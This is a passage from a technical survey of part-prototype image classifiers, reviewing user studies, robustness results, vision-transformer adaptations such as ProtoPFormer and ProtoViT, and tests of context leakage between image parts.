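In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They compared four methods on bird photographs: the prototype classifiers ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heatmaps, GradCAM (a descendant of the class activation map) and BagNet. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names to keep participants from using prior knowledge, and simplified the prototype explanations because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming.

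| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct species picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly. Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, so explanations tended to create trust even when the model was wrong. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but GradCAM's ordinary heatmaps helped people more in picking the right species. On the same task with photographs the model had misclassified, GradCAM users scored 26.4%, about chance. Kim and colleagues did not run this test for the prototype methods.

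They also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant relationship either. Hoffmann and colleagues had used noise to expose this gap between human and model judgments of similarity, and these results show it on unaltered pictures. Participants still liked the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

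The study tested simulatability for GradCAM and BagNet by asking participants to pick the species that the model had predicted. On correctly classified photographs, they succeeded 69.2% of the time with GradCAM and 50.4% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter design by Fel, Colin and others, in which participants first study examples of predictions with explanations and then predict the model's output for new images without explanations. This tests whether the explanations have taught them something general about the model.

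### Replies: better displays, training and designs

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) blamed some of these results on the study design. HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings, which different people use differently, and hid the similarity values that the model relies on. It also kept ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include a bird's body when the real activation is on the background. The paper's own online study of six prototype classifiers and ACE outlined only the area where activation exceeded 70% and asked participants to choose between pairs.

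Participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes as meaningful parts, 90% of ProtoTree's and 66% of ProtoPNet's. But when they judged whether a prototype and its match in a new photograph showed the same thing, the best results were only 43% for TesNet and 40% for ProtoPNet, even with the clearer display. In the simulatability test, participants correctly guessed ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time, TesNet's 93% and ProtoPool's 49%. However, this test was easy because it included only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Each prototype was also labelled with its class number, so participants could have counted numbers without looking at the pictures.

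Changes to training have worked better. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. They also passed each image through the network a second time with only the highlighted region visible, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. With both changes, ProtoPNet's location change fell from 24.0% to 8.5%, its activation change from 23.7% to 1.7% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.6, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%. ProtoPool hardly benefited, as its location change fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%.

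The remedies that Hoffmann and colleagues tried differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy. Compressing training images at random brought accuracy on uncompressed bird images back to 76.3% with ResNet-18 and made the similarities much less erratic. Training on adversarial noise cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%.

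*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) changes the design by using a segmentation model to cut each photograph into meaningful pieces and running each piece through the convolutional network separately, so a prototype's score cannot depend on anything outside its piece. On the birds, the better of its two versions was 73.0% accurate, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet trained under the same conditions. Its consistency was only 6.1%, against 47.1% for ProtoPNet, because the segmentation model rarely cut two birds of the same species in the same way. It also scored lower on distinctiveness because its highlighted regions overlapped much more. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) instead starts from ordinarily trained classifiers. It reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier prototype networks on four convolutional backbones, and stability gains of 11 points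 or more.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottlenecks over prototypes where security matters, because a bottleneck has no projection step to exploit, and if it learns a shortcut, the shortcut will at least have a name. They know of no one who has tried a backdoor attack on a bottleneck, so the advice is untested. Leakage also weakens the case for bottlenecks, because a shortcut can pass through under the name of an unrelated concept. Debole and colleagues do not think leakage is always a defect, citing work in which it made a model respond better to users' corrections.

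## How have prototype classifiers been rebuilt for vision transformers?

Even on a convolutional network, ProtoPNet's similarity scores often don't match what people see, and its rectangles leave out part of the evidence. On a vision transformer, many of its prototypes stop responding to the object at all, which is a more basic problem. Most of the repairs published since 2022 restrict which patches a prototype may match. They differ in whether they require a prototype to come from a real photograph.

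### ProtoPNet on a transformer backbone

The simplest approach keeps ProtoPNet's prototype layer and replaces the convolutional network beneath it with a vision transformer. Without the class token, the 196 patch tokens of a 224-pixel image form a 14 × 14 grid that the prototype layer can treat like a convolutional feature map. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *ProtoPFormer* with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about 22 million parameters. On the 200 bird species, ProtoPNet reached 84.04% accuracy, against 84.28% for the same transformer with an ordinary classification layer. They describe a notable loss of performance, but in their table the loss for ProtoPNet is small and uneven. Across three transformers and three datasets (birds, dogs and cars), it beat the plain transformer four times and lost by at most 2.2 points. Some of its successors did much worse. TesNet, for example,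 scored 75.1% on the dogs with DeiT-S, against 89.0% for the plain transformer.

The explanations deteriorated more than the accuracy. In the example pictures, the patches most similar to a prototype were scattered across the image, many of them in the background, and two of the prototypes active for a red-winged blackbird matched mainly its surroundings. Xue and colleagues call this "prototype distraction". They tested ProtoPNet without its projection step or its cluster and separation losses, because the model was more accurate that way. The cluster loss pulls prototypes toward patches of the right class, so its absence may account for some of the scatter.

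*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier methods more directly, using each one's official code. Its main backbone was DINOv2 ViT-B, a larger transformer trained on unlabelled images. The table gives the results on the birds with five prototypes per class. Deformable ProtoPNet splits each prototype into pieces that can shift with the bird's pose, and EvalProtoPNet was published with the consistency and stability scores.

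| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.30 | 63.84 | 11.99 | 88.16 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.83 | 80.43 | 10.34 | 88.14 |
| ProtoPool | 29.27 | 57.49 | 89.62 | 89.90 |
| TesNet | 58.60 | 74.60 | 81.93 | 90.35 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.80 | 74.40 | 72.12 | 90.06 |

On a vision transformer, ProtoPNet classified well, but only about 1% of its prototypes consistently marked the same body part, and the five prototypes for each species mostly highlighted the same place. Meinert and colleagues had measured a consistency of 47.1% for a convolutional ProtoPNet, though under different conditions. Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes hardly moved under noise but still marked no consistent part, which shows that stability means little by itself.

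The likely cause is attention. After several layers, a patch of sky beside the bird can carry enough information to identify the species, and the classification loss does not favor the patch that shows the head. But the transformer cannot be the whole explanation, because TesNet and EvalProtoPNet did far better on the same backbone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the two models' orthogonality losses push the prototypes of a class in different directions.

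### A foreground mask and a penalty for scattered matches

Xue and colleagues' ProtoPFormer uses two sets of prototypes. It compares the class token with ten global prototypes per bird species, and the patch tokens with ten local prototypes per species. Each set produces class scores using ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5, which ProtoPFormer keeps fixed. The final score is a weighted sum of the global and local scores, $z=\lambda_g z_g+\lambda_l z_l$.

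To keep the local prototypes off the background, ProtoPFormer estimates how much each patch contributed to the class token. It uses attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(l)},\qquad \tilde A^{(0)}=I .$$

Here $A_h^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for what each token carries over unchanged. The product adds up the contributions of all paths from a patch to the class token. If the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.3, and patch A gave patch B a weight of 0.5 one layer earlier, that path adds 0.15 to the score of patch B. After the second-to-last layer, the network keeps the 81 patches with the highest scores (121 for cars, which fill more of the picture). In the last layer, it zeroes the attention to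 all other patches, and the local prototypes can match only the patches it kept.

The mask acts only in the last layer, so the bird's patches keep any background information they absorbed in earlier layers. It also relies on rollout, which is a rough guide to relevance. Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025) found in *PiPViT* that rollout often highlights less relevant patches on retinal scans, and they point out that it leaves out every part of the network except attention.

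The other repair works on the shape of the similarity map. If a local prototype has similarity $s_i$ to the kept patch at grid position $x_i$, the map has a centre and a spread, as a two-dimensional bell curve would:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^{\top}}{\sum_i s_i-1}.$$

One loss term pushes apart the centres of a class's $m$ local prototypes, and another shrinks the spread of each:

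$$L_\mu=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(2-\lVert\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2,\,0\big),\qquad L_\sigma=\mathrm{tr}\big(\max(0,\hat\Sigma-1)\big).$$

Suppose we measure positions in grid cells. Two prototypes with centres one cell apart add 2 − 1 = 1 to the first sum for each ordering of the pair. If the centres are two cells apart, they add nothing. A map with a horizontal variance of 4 and a vertical variance of 2 adds (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4 to the second term.

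With DeiT-S, ProtoPFormer reached 84.85% accuracy on the birds, slightly more than the plain transformer. Either branch can correct the other. For one indigo bunting, the global prototypes gave the boat-tailed grackle a slightly higher score, but the local ones matched the blue head, the belly and the black feet, and the combined score gave the right species. The global branch explains less because the class token doesn't correspond to any location in the image. A user can only look at the images most similar to a global prototype, which seem to group by pose, such as a dog seen from the front or from the side.

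The evidence that ProtoPFormer fixes distraction is a set of heatmaps that highlight heads, bellies and feet. Accuracy cannot show whether the repairs work, because they barely affect it. With the smaller DeiT-Ti, varying the number of patches kept from 64 to 144 changed bird accuracy by less than 0.5 points, as did varying the weight of either loss term. Xue and colleagues do not report consistency or a similar score.

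### Whether a prototype must come from a photograph

ProtoPFormer omits projection, the step that ties each ProtoPNet prototype to a real training photograph. Xue and colleagues left it out because it lowered accuracy on transformers, and because they regard their prototypes as abstractions from the whole training set, so no single patch needs to match them.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. They argue that without projection, a prototype is an arbitrary vector. One can still look up the closest training patch, but it may be very far from the prototype, in which case the user can't learn from it what the network compared. They also object to the global branch, because a vector learned to match class tokens has no visual counterpart. In their view, adding a prototype layer without well-defined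 examples does not make a network more interpretable.

They also attribute the lost accuracy to prototypes that did not lie close enough to any patch before the move. This fits how ProtoPFormer is trained. ProtoPNet's guarantee that projection does little harm holds only for small moves, and the cluster loss keeps the moves small. ProtoPFormer has no cluster loss, so its prototypes can settle far from every real feature, and projecting them would then change the classifier. The drop that Xue and colleagues observed may therefore come more from their training objective than from the transformer. ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, supports this reading because it projects its prototypes and still classifies about as well as the plain transformer.

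However, projection guarantees less than its defenders suggest. It links every prototype to a photograph, but doesn't ensure that the resemblance is meaningful. Baniecki and Biecek exploited this step to give a ProtoViT bird classifier car prototypes. There are also other ways to define a prototype's examples. Ma and colleagues accept ProtoConcept, an earlier method that defines a prototype as a ball in feature space and explains it with all the training patches inside the ball.

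### Prototypes made of several patches

A transformer's 14 × 14 grid is finer than the 7 × 7 grid of a typical convolutional network, so four patches cover the area of one convolutional cell. ProtoViT therefore builds each prototype from $K=4$ sub-prototypes, each matching one patch. The matched patches need not form a square and can follow the curve of a tail or wing.

The network first subtracts the class token from every patch token, $z^i=z^i_{\text{patch}}-z_{\text{class}}$. Ma and colleagues intend this to remove what all patches have in common and leave what is special about each position. It then pairs sub-prototypes with patches by greedy matching:

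1. Compute the cosine similarity between every sub-prototype and every patch.
2. Pair the two that are most similar, and remove both from the search.
3. Pick the best remaining pair among the patches within $r$ positions of the last one chosen, in any direction (with $r=1$, the eight surrounding patches).
4. Repeat until every sub-prototype has a patch.

The restriction in step 3 is the adjacency mask. In this invented example, four patches lie in a row, the prototype represents a beak, and only two sub-prototypes are in use.

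| | Sky | Beak | Throat | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-prototype a | 0.20 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sub-prototype b | 0.10 | 0.85 | **0.55** | 0.80 |

Sub-prototype a matches the beak. Without the mask, b would match the foot, for a total of 1.70, and the explanation would mix two unrelated parts. The mask limits b to the sky or the throat, which brings the total to 1.45. Ma and colleagues saw a similar mix when they removed the mask. On a photograph of a least tern, one sub-prototype matched the beak and others matched the feet, which are also thin.

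Some features need fewer than four patches. Each sub-prototype has a switch $\mathbb 1_{jk}$, which starts at 1 and which training can turn to 0. If $i(k)$ is the patch matched to sub-prototype $k$, the similarity of prototype $j$ is

$$g_j=\frac{K}{\sum_k \mathbb 1_{jk}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1_{jk}\,\cos\big(z^{i(k)},p_j^k\big).$$

The factor in front restores the scale, so a prototype with three remaining pieces can still reach the maximum of 4.

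Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Ma and colleagues use cosine-similarity versions of ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses and add two more. An orthogonality loss makes the prototypes of a species differ, and a coherence loss keeps the pieces of each prototype similar. The coherence loss is $1-\cos(p_j^k,p_j^s)$ for the two least similar pieces of each prototype, averaged over all prototypes. Without it, one prototype for the myrtle warbler mixed wing and belly. The next stage adjusts only the switches and prunes the pieces that do not fit. Projection then moves each prototype to the most similar group of patches in a training image, and the last stage refits the final layer. Because every token corresponds to one square of the image, ProtoViT can outline the matched patches exactly, whereas ProtoPNet has to enlarge a coarse map.

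On the birds, ProtoViT reached 85.37% with DeiT-S, compared with 84.85% for ProtoPFormer and 84.28% for the plain transformer. The half-point lead over ProtoPFormer means little, because Ma and colleagues trained on cropped photographs, expanded by rotation and distortion to about 1,200 per species, and copied the other figures from the ProtoPFormer paper, which used uncropped images. The result still shows that a transformer can keep its accuracy with projected prototypes.

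Their ablations again show that accuracy is a poor measure of the explanations. Accuracy barely changed when they removed the adjacency mask (85.13%) or the coherence loss (85.45%), although both removals visibly muddled the prototypes. Leaving out the class token lowered accuracy to 84.12%. Subtracting this token from every patch vector seems at odds with the criticism of ProtoPFormer, because it gives each vector information about the whole image. However, Ma and colleagues checked whether changes outside the highlighted patches affect the scores, and found ProtoViT roughly as robust as convolutional prototype models.

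ProtoViT did best in a small user study. Ten college students with some background in machine learning looked at explanations for ten birds and rated, from 1 to 4, how well they understood each one and how confident they were. The product of the two ratings averaged 13.4 out of 16 for ProtoViT and below 9 for both ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet. These ratings measure whether people feel they understand an explanation, and the HIVE experiments found that people can feel this and still believe wrong predictions. In one case, ProtoViT's explanation was useful because it exposed a probable labelling error in the dataset. The model classified a bird labelled "summer tanager" as a scarlet tanager because of its black wings, which summer tanagers don't have.

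### Prototypes as cluster means

Zhu and colleagues address a different problem, that several prototypes of a class tend to highlight the same part. They sort the image patches of each species into groups and use the average of each group as a prototype, rather than learning prototypes through the classification loss.

The backbone stays frozen during this stage. The method removes background patches, which leaves $N$ patches of one class, and computes their similarities $S$ to the class's $K$ prototypes. It then looks for an assignment $A$ of patches to prototypes that solves

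$$\max_{A}\;\mathrm{Tr}\big(A^{\top}S\big)\quad\text{with}\quad A\mathbf 1_K=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1_N,\quad A^{\top}\mathbf 1_N=\tfrac1K\mathbf 1_K .$$

The first condition gives every patch the same weight, and the second gives every prototype an equal share of the patches. This is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from $N$ suppliers to $K$ warehouses of equal size at the lowest cost. The equal shares prevent duplicates, as an invented example with four patches and two prototypes shows.

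| Patch | Similarity to prototype 1 | Similarity to prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head, photo A | **0.90** | 0.40 |
| Head, photo B | **0.85** | 0.45 |
| Wing | 0.60 | **0.55** |
| Leg | 0.55 | **0.50** |

If each patch went to its nearest prototype, all four would go to prototype 1 and prototype 2 would get none. If the prototypes must share the patches equally, the wing and leg patches move to prototype 2 because their similarity drops the least, and the total similarity falls only from 2.90 to 2.80. For speed, Zhu and colleagues solve a smoothed version of this problem with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of $\exp(S/\kappa)$ in turn until both conditions hold. After each batch of images, every prototype moves slightly toward the mean of its assigned patches.

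The second stage keeps the prototypes and the original backbone fixed and inserts a new transformer block. The block initially passes its input through unchanged and is then trained to distinguish the species. An extra loss pulls every patch toward its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the class. The class score is a weighted average of the best matches to the class's own prototypes, so matches to other species' prototypes cannot lower it.

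With DINOv2 ViT-B and five prototypes per class, this model reached 90.82% accuracy, 66.40% consistency, 82.97% stability and 94.45% distinctiveness. The clearest gain is in distinctiveness, while EvalProtoPNet scores slightly higher on consistency. The ablation measures what each component contributes, though the full model's scores differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

| Version | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
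|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints on the assignment | 4.09 | 75.50 | 49.47 | 9.25 |
| Background patches kept | 28.40 | 82.33 | 92.69 | 64.29 |
| No adaptation of the features | 63.74 | 83.37 | 96.07 | 77.96 |
| Adaptation without the extra loss | 55.61 | 77.67 | 80.41 | 90.78 |
| Full model | 66.40 | 82.97 | 96.74 | 91.02 |

In the third row, with the backbone unchanged, averages of DINOv2's patch features already classify 78% of the birds correctly and mark body parts almost as consistently as the finished model. Much of the prototypes' quality therefore comes from pretraining. On DINO ViT-B, an older backbone from the same family, consistency was only 47.2%. The second row shows that prototypes can be distinct without being meaningful, since patches of sky and grass also lie in different places.

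A cluster mean is an unusual case in the dispute over projection. It does not equal any single training patch, but it is not arbitrary, because it is the average of a known group of patches. The nearest training patch only illustrates the mean, and it does so better when the group is tighter.

### When small parts are not enough

All these repairs assume that a good prototype is small and local. Oghbaie and colleagues question whether this holds in medicine. Knowing that a red patch is present may be enough to recognise a bird, but an eye doctor also needs to know how far a pocket of fluid extends. In one of their retinal scans, the five most active prototypes of a ProtoPNet mostly highlighted the same region, which was not the fluid. PIP-Net responded to fluid but did not capture its extent.

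PiPViT, by Oghbaie and colleagues, adapts PIP-Net to a transformer and treats the long range of attention as an advantage. It uses each channel of the patch features as a prototype instead of learning separate prototype vectors, and a softmax across the channels makes every patch belong mainly to one prototype. During pretraining, the network receives two altered versions of each scan and learns to give corresponding patches the same prototype. It repeats this at three image resolutions to handle lesions of different sizes. Oghbaie and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four datasets of retinal scans and prototypes that correspond to clinical signs. Because PiPViT has no prototype vectors to project, it faces the same objection as ProtoPFormer, that the scans shown for a channel are examples of what activates it, not what the network compares inputs with.

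### Shared dictionaries on frozen backbones

If pretrained features already separate object parts, an interpretable classifier may not need to retrain the transformer. Two methods from 2026 skip this retraining and replace the prototypes of each class with one dictionary for all classes.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) learns a codebook of vectors, called codes, typically ten times as many as there are classes. Training matches each patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code toward the patch, while the backbone stays fixed. Each code approaches the average of its patches, much as in Zhu's method but without class labels. A second stage trains the classifier. A sharp softmax turns each patch's similarities into probabilities over all codes, and a code's score is its highest probability across the patches. A layer with non-negative weights then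 adds up the scores for each class.

This barely lowers accuracy. With a newer version of DeiT-Small, ProtoQuant matched the plain transformer at 86.9% on the birds. It also works on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and on which most earlier prototype models had failed to reach good accuracy. ProtoQuant scored 80.13% there with ViT-B/16, against 80.70% for the backbone alone. However, the explanations can be long. When each class could use only its ten strongest codes, bird accuracy on a convolutional backbone fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, then recovered to 86.1% after further training. The codes also follow body parts no better than the original ProtoPNet's prototypes. ProtoQuant scored 0.47 and ProtoPNet 0.46 on purity, which measures how reliably a prototype's best matches show the same annotated part.

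Janusz and colleagues describe their codes as grounded in the training data and ProtoPFormer's prototypes as ungrounded. They use "grounded" more loosely than Ma and colleagues, whose ProtoViT prototypes are each the feature of particular patches in one photograph. A code is the centre of a cluster and may not match any patch exactly.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) makes the dictionary stricter. It learns 1,024 prototypes, called concepts, on a frozen DINOv2 without class labels or text. For each image, it selects the 16 concepts that match best overall and assigns every location to exactly one of them, which divides the image into non-overlapping regions. Since one wheel can look very different from another, DisParQ also measures how each region deviates from its concept and rounds the deviation to an entry in a second codebook, called an attribute. A small transformer,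 the decoder, receives only the concepts, their locations and their attributes, and learns to reproduce the backbone's summary of the image. A linear classifier then works on the reproduced summary.

The description preserves most of the backbone's accuracy. Accuracy was 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% for DINOv2, and 89.4% on the birds, against 90.4%. Without the attributes it fell by 12.2 points, so a list of parts alone would not be enough. In a study with 120 participants, people saw a prototype and picked the matching region in a new image from four options. They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, a dictionary built on a backbone trained with text. This is better evidence than a rating of clarity because participants could answer incorrectly.

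In exchange, DisParQ gives up ProtoPNet's simple arithmetic, which a user can check by hand, because its decoder mixes all the regions through attention before they reach the classifier. The concept dictionary is built into the network, but Pardyl and colleagues measure each concept's importance post hoc, by deleting the concept, running the decoder again and recording how far the class score drops.

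Some designs still use convolutional networks. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives every class a fixed set of perpendicular directions instead of learned prototypes, and a softmax at each location lets only a few of them respond strongly there. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, OPAL reached 85.6% on the birds, compared with 84.2% for the network alone. Carretero and colleagues write that OPAL relies on the locality of convolutional layers to tie its evidence to places in the image, and that a transformer version would need a way for prototypes to compete for individual tokens. ProtoQuant and DisParQ both have such a mechanism, but only on frozen transformers, whereas OPAL trains its backbone together with the classifier.

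## Does the evidence a vision transformer credits to a part come from that part?

The repairs described so far control where a prototype may match, but the token at that location can also carry information about other parts of the image. If the token on a sparrow's head carries information about the wing, the explanation "this head looks like that head" may rest partly on the wing. Context leakage occurs when an explanation credits evidence to one region of an input although it comes from another. A test published in 2024 suggested that leakage was no worse in a transformer than in convolutional networks, but two papers from 2026 used different tests and found a lot of it.

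### How attention spreads information

A small calculation shows how quickly attention could blend an image. Take 196 patch tokens and 12 layers. Suppose that in every layer, each token keeps half of its content and takes the other half from the average of all the tokens. After $L$ layers, the share of a token's content that comes from its own patch is

$$s_L=\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{L}+\frac{1-(1/2)^{L}}{196}.$$

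The first term is the content that has stayed in the token through every layer. Everything else has been averaged at least once, so it comes equally from all 196 patches. The token's own patch contributes 50.3% of its content after one layer, 6.7% after four, 0.9% after eight and 0.53% after twelve. After twelve layers, every other patch contributes 0.51%, so the token on the bird's head contains hardly more content from the head than from any single patch of sky.

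This is attention rollout, the method behind ProtoPFormer's foreground mask, applied to perfectly even attention. Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced rollout, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes it in the same form, with equal weight on what attention mixes in and what each token carries over. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls the equal split an unjustified assumption. *GlobEnc* (2022) cites measurements on language models in which the content that tokens carried over outweighed what attention mixed in. The split strongly affects the result. If each token kept 90% per layer instead of half, 28.6% of its content would still be its own after twelve layers.

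Real attention is also much less even. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that heads in the highest layers of the networks it examined attended across the whole image, yet tokens away from the edges stayed most similar to the patch at their own position. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found local features in deep layers, and suggests that the network spreads global information over all the tokens in the last layer, which is the one prototype classifiers usually use. The range of attention also depends on training. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found only long-range heads in the last layers of transformers trained on labels or with DINO, but a mixture of ranges in those trained to reconstruct images.

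Information can also spread through the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer in which the class token attends only to itself. Suppose every patch token gives the class token an attention weight of at least $\epsilon$ in every layer. After $L$ layers, the distance between the patch tokens and the class token, relative to the class token's length, is at most $(1-\epsilon/2)^L$ times its starting value. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and twelve layers, at most about 54% of the distance remains.

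### ProtoViT on the misalignment benchmark

Because attention might break the link between a token and its patch, Ma and colleagues tested ProtoViT on the spatial misalignment benchmark, in which an attack changes the pixels outside the highlighted region to lower a prototype's similarity. The location change was 21.7% for ProtoViT against 24.0% for the convolutional ProtoPNet, the activation change was 2.9% against 23.7%, and the rank change was 1.3 against 13.5. TesNet, the most robust of the convolutional models, had a smaller location change than ProtoViT but slightly larger activation and rank changes. The attack lowered ProtoViT's accuracy from 85.4% to 82.8%. Ma and colleagues concluded that ProtoViT is at least as robust as the convolutional models, though not immune.

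Some of this robustness comes from ProtoViT's design. Removing the adjacency mask raised the location change to 33.0%, and removing the coherence loss raised it to 31.7%. Removing the class token, which carries information about the whole image, lowered it to 17.8%.

However, the benchmark can miss leakage because Sacha and colleagues limited how far the attack may alter the surroundings. The rest of the bird remains visible, so a prototype that responds to the bird's overall appearance can keep most of its score. The activation change also depends on how a model measures similarity. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity drops steeply when a near-perfect match gets slightly worse, while ProtoViT's cosine similarity does not, so part of the gap between 23.7% and 2.9% may come from the similarity measure rather than the backbone.

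### Reading the wing from the head

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured what a part's features contain. They divided each bird into parts with PDiscoFormer, their earlier network that finds object parts without part labels, and computed each part's feature vector in two ways. Late masking, used in most part-based classifiers, passes the whole image through the transformer and then averages the tokens inside the part's mask. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so a part's vector can depend only on its own patches.

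They then trained a linear classifier on each part's vector to predict the attributes of all the parts, such as wing colour. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is high if the classifier ranks images with the attribute above images without it. For a body part $g$, let $\mathcal K_g^+$ be the discovered parts that match it and $\mathcal K_g^-$ the others. The part specificity is

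$$\mathrm{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k .$$

If the head's vector predicts wing colour as well as the wing's vector does, specificity is zero. This alone would not prove leakage, because birds with black heads often have black wings, so a network given only the head could still predict wing colour. Early masking shows how much specificity remains when such correlations are the only link between the parts.

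| Backbone | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE (trained to reconstruct images) | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Across the seven backbones tested both ways, early masking made specificity 1.2 to 3.7 times as high on the birds and about 4 to 15 times as high on the faces. Backbones trained specially for local features did only a little better under late masking, scoring at most 0.047 on the birds and 0.094 on the faces. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that tokens stay local, because a token can resemble its own patch more than any other and still hold information about the rest of the object that a linear classifier can read.

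On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, a transformer pretrained on X-rays, the rate rose from 53% with late masking to 62% with early masking. Their two-stage model, which first finds the parts and then encodes each one separately, raised the rate from 58% to 76%. But any contact between the two areas counted as overlap, and the two-stage model drew larger regions, so some of the gain may come from their size.

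Separate encoding lowers accuracy where context helps. mAP fell from 72.0 to 63.5 on the faces, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on the birds. Adding the scores of the unrestricted first stage raised mAP above the original values, to 73.9 and 36.3, but the combined prediction then depends on leaky features again. The two-stage model also processes images at less than half the speed.

### Encoding each region alone

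A linear classifier that can read the wing from the head proves that the information is present. Whether prototype classifiers rely on it is a separate question, which Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested with what they call an isolation audit:

1. Take the regions that a trained classifier uses in its explanation of an image.
2. Pass the patch tokens of one region through the transformer together with the class token, with all other patch tokens removed from the sequence.
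3. Repeat this for every region, combine the results with the classifier's own decision rule, and measure accuracy.
4. Retrain the last four layers and the classification layer under the same restriction, and measure accuracy again.

Two further measures work on pixels. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for region $n$ of the intact image. Let $A_n$ be its evidence for that region when the auditor removes all the other regions, and $B_n$ its evidence when she removes only region $n$. Removing a region means replacing its pixels with the mean colour, a blur or noise. Then

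$$\text{cross-part change}=\frac{\sum_n |A_n-E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|},\qquad
\text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n |B_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a bird's head 3 points of evidence and its wing 2. Removing the wing lowers the head's evidence to 2 points, and removing the head lowers the wing's to 1.5. The cross-part change is (1 + 0.5) / 5 = 30%. If the head still gets 2.4 points when its own pixels are removed, and the wing still gets 1.6 when its own are removed, the retained evidence is (2.4 + 1.6) / 5 = 80%. Ideally, both percentages would be close to zero.

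Tomczyk and colleagues also tested whether an explanation predicts the effect of removing a part. They ranked the parts of each image by their claimed contribution and correlated this ranking with the actual effect of removing each part. The table gives the results for the bird images, with removed parts replaced by the mean colour. SOP is a classifier that already encodes groups of patches separately, and IsoPartFormer is the paper's own model.

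| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Isolated (%) | Retrained (%) | Cross-part change (%) | Retained (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 | 0.23 |
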